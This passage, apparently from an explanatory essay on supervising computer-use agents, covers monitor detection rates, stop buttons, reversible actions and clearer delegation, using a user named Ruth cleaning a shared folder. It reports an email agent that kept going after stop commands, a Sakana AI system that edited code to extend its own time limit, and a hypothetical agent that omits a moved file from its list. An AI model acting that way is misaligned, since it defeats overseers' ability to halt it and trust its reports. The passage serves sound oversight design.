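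The monitors were better at finding changes to documented behaviour. With the graph, Kimi K3 warned about 88% of the altered programs and 22% of those that needed no warning. Written requirements may help a monitor catch silent defects by giving it something to compare the work with, but deliberately planted changes may also be easier to find than natural ones. We can't tell from the real sessions how well monitors find choices that users never noticed, because the researchers identified the important choices from users' complaints.

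### Stopping and undoing

When Ruth leaned forward, Owen let go of the mouse. A stop button can replace that interruption only if the supervisor knows when to press it. Passi and Singh argue that to intervene in time, people need to know what the agent can and can't do, observe what it is doing, and have real control over it. They think developers tend to add buttons and approval prompts because these are easier to build than a clear account of the agent's work.

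The stop button also has to work when the agent doesn't cooperate. Yue's email agent carried on after typed commands to stop. Passi and Singh also cite 2024 tests of a research system made by Sakana AI. When its experiments ran over their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A dependable stop button should therefore cut off the agent's access through an outside system that the agent can't change.

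Ruth can't press a stop button fast enough to prevent a deletion that takes less than a second. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, such as making a draft, doing a trial run or moving files to a recycle bin. Ruth can then undo a mistake after it happens. This uses some storage space and delays the final deletion, and it doesn't help if the agent has already sent an email or if she notices a draft is missing after the bin has been emptied. Magentic-UI users also wanted to return to the step that had gone wrong, change it and continue from there, which would make stopping less disruptive.

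Ruth also needs permission and time to use these controls. Passi and Singh recommend that organizations specify who may halt an agent or demand a rerun and treat checking as part of the job. Otherwise an employee may take the blame for failures they had no practical way to prevent.

### Ruth's request, rewritten

The table shows how several of these substitutes would work for the shared folder. The second approval request is a fallback if Ruth has typed the vague instruction.

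| | Vague version | Clearer version |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Get rid of the old stuff." | "In the annual report folder, move exact duplicates and stray screenshots to the bin. Keep every draft, however old. If you aren't sure about a file, leave it and list it at the end." |
| Approval request | "Delete 11 files? Approve or deny." | "I took 'old stuff' to include drafts over a year old. That covers 11 drafts, including two you opened last week. I haven't moved anything. Should I keep all 11, keep just those two, or move all 11 to the bin? You can restore them for 30 days." |

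"Keep every draft" is probably the most valuable part of the new instruction, because the results from Huang and colleagues suggest that agents seldom ask about limits nobody has mentioned. But Ruth will write it only if she realizes the drafts are at risk. If she doesn't, the approval request has to reveal the misunderstanding. With the clearer request, she can see what the agent thinks she meant and give a response between yes and no, as several Magentic-UI users had wanted to do.

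Adding detail eventually defeats the purpose of delegating. If Ruth listed every file to delete, she might as well tidy the folder herself. The biology team had a similar argument about how much of the scientific method to put in an agent's instructions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, but detailed ones cost more to run. Long approval requests also help only up to a point, so Ruth's agent should save them for files that would be hard to replace or that don't clearly fit her instruction.

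Neither version protects Ruth if the agent moves a twelfth draft and leaves it off its list. To catch that, she would need a record the agent didn't write, such as the contents of the bin.
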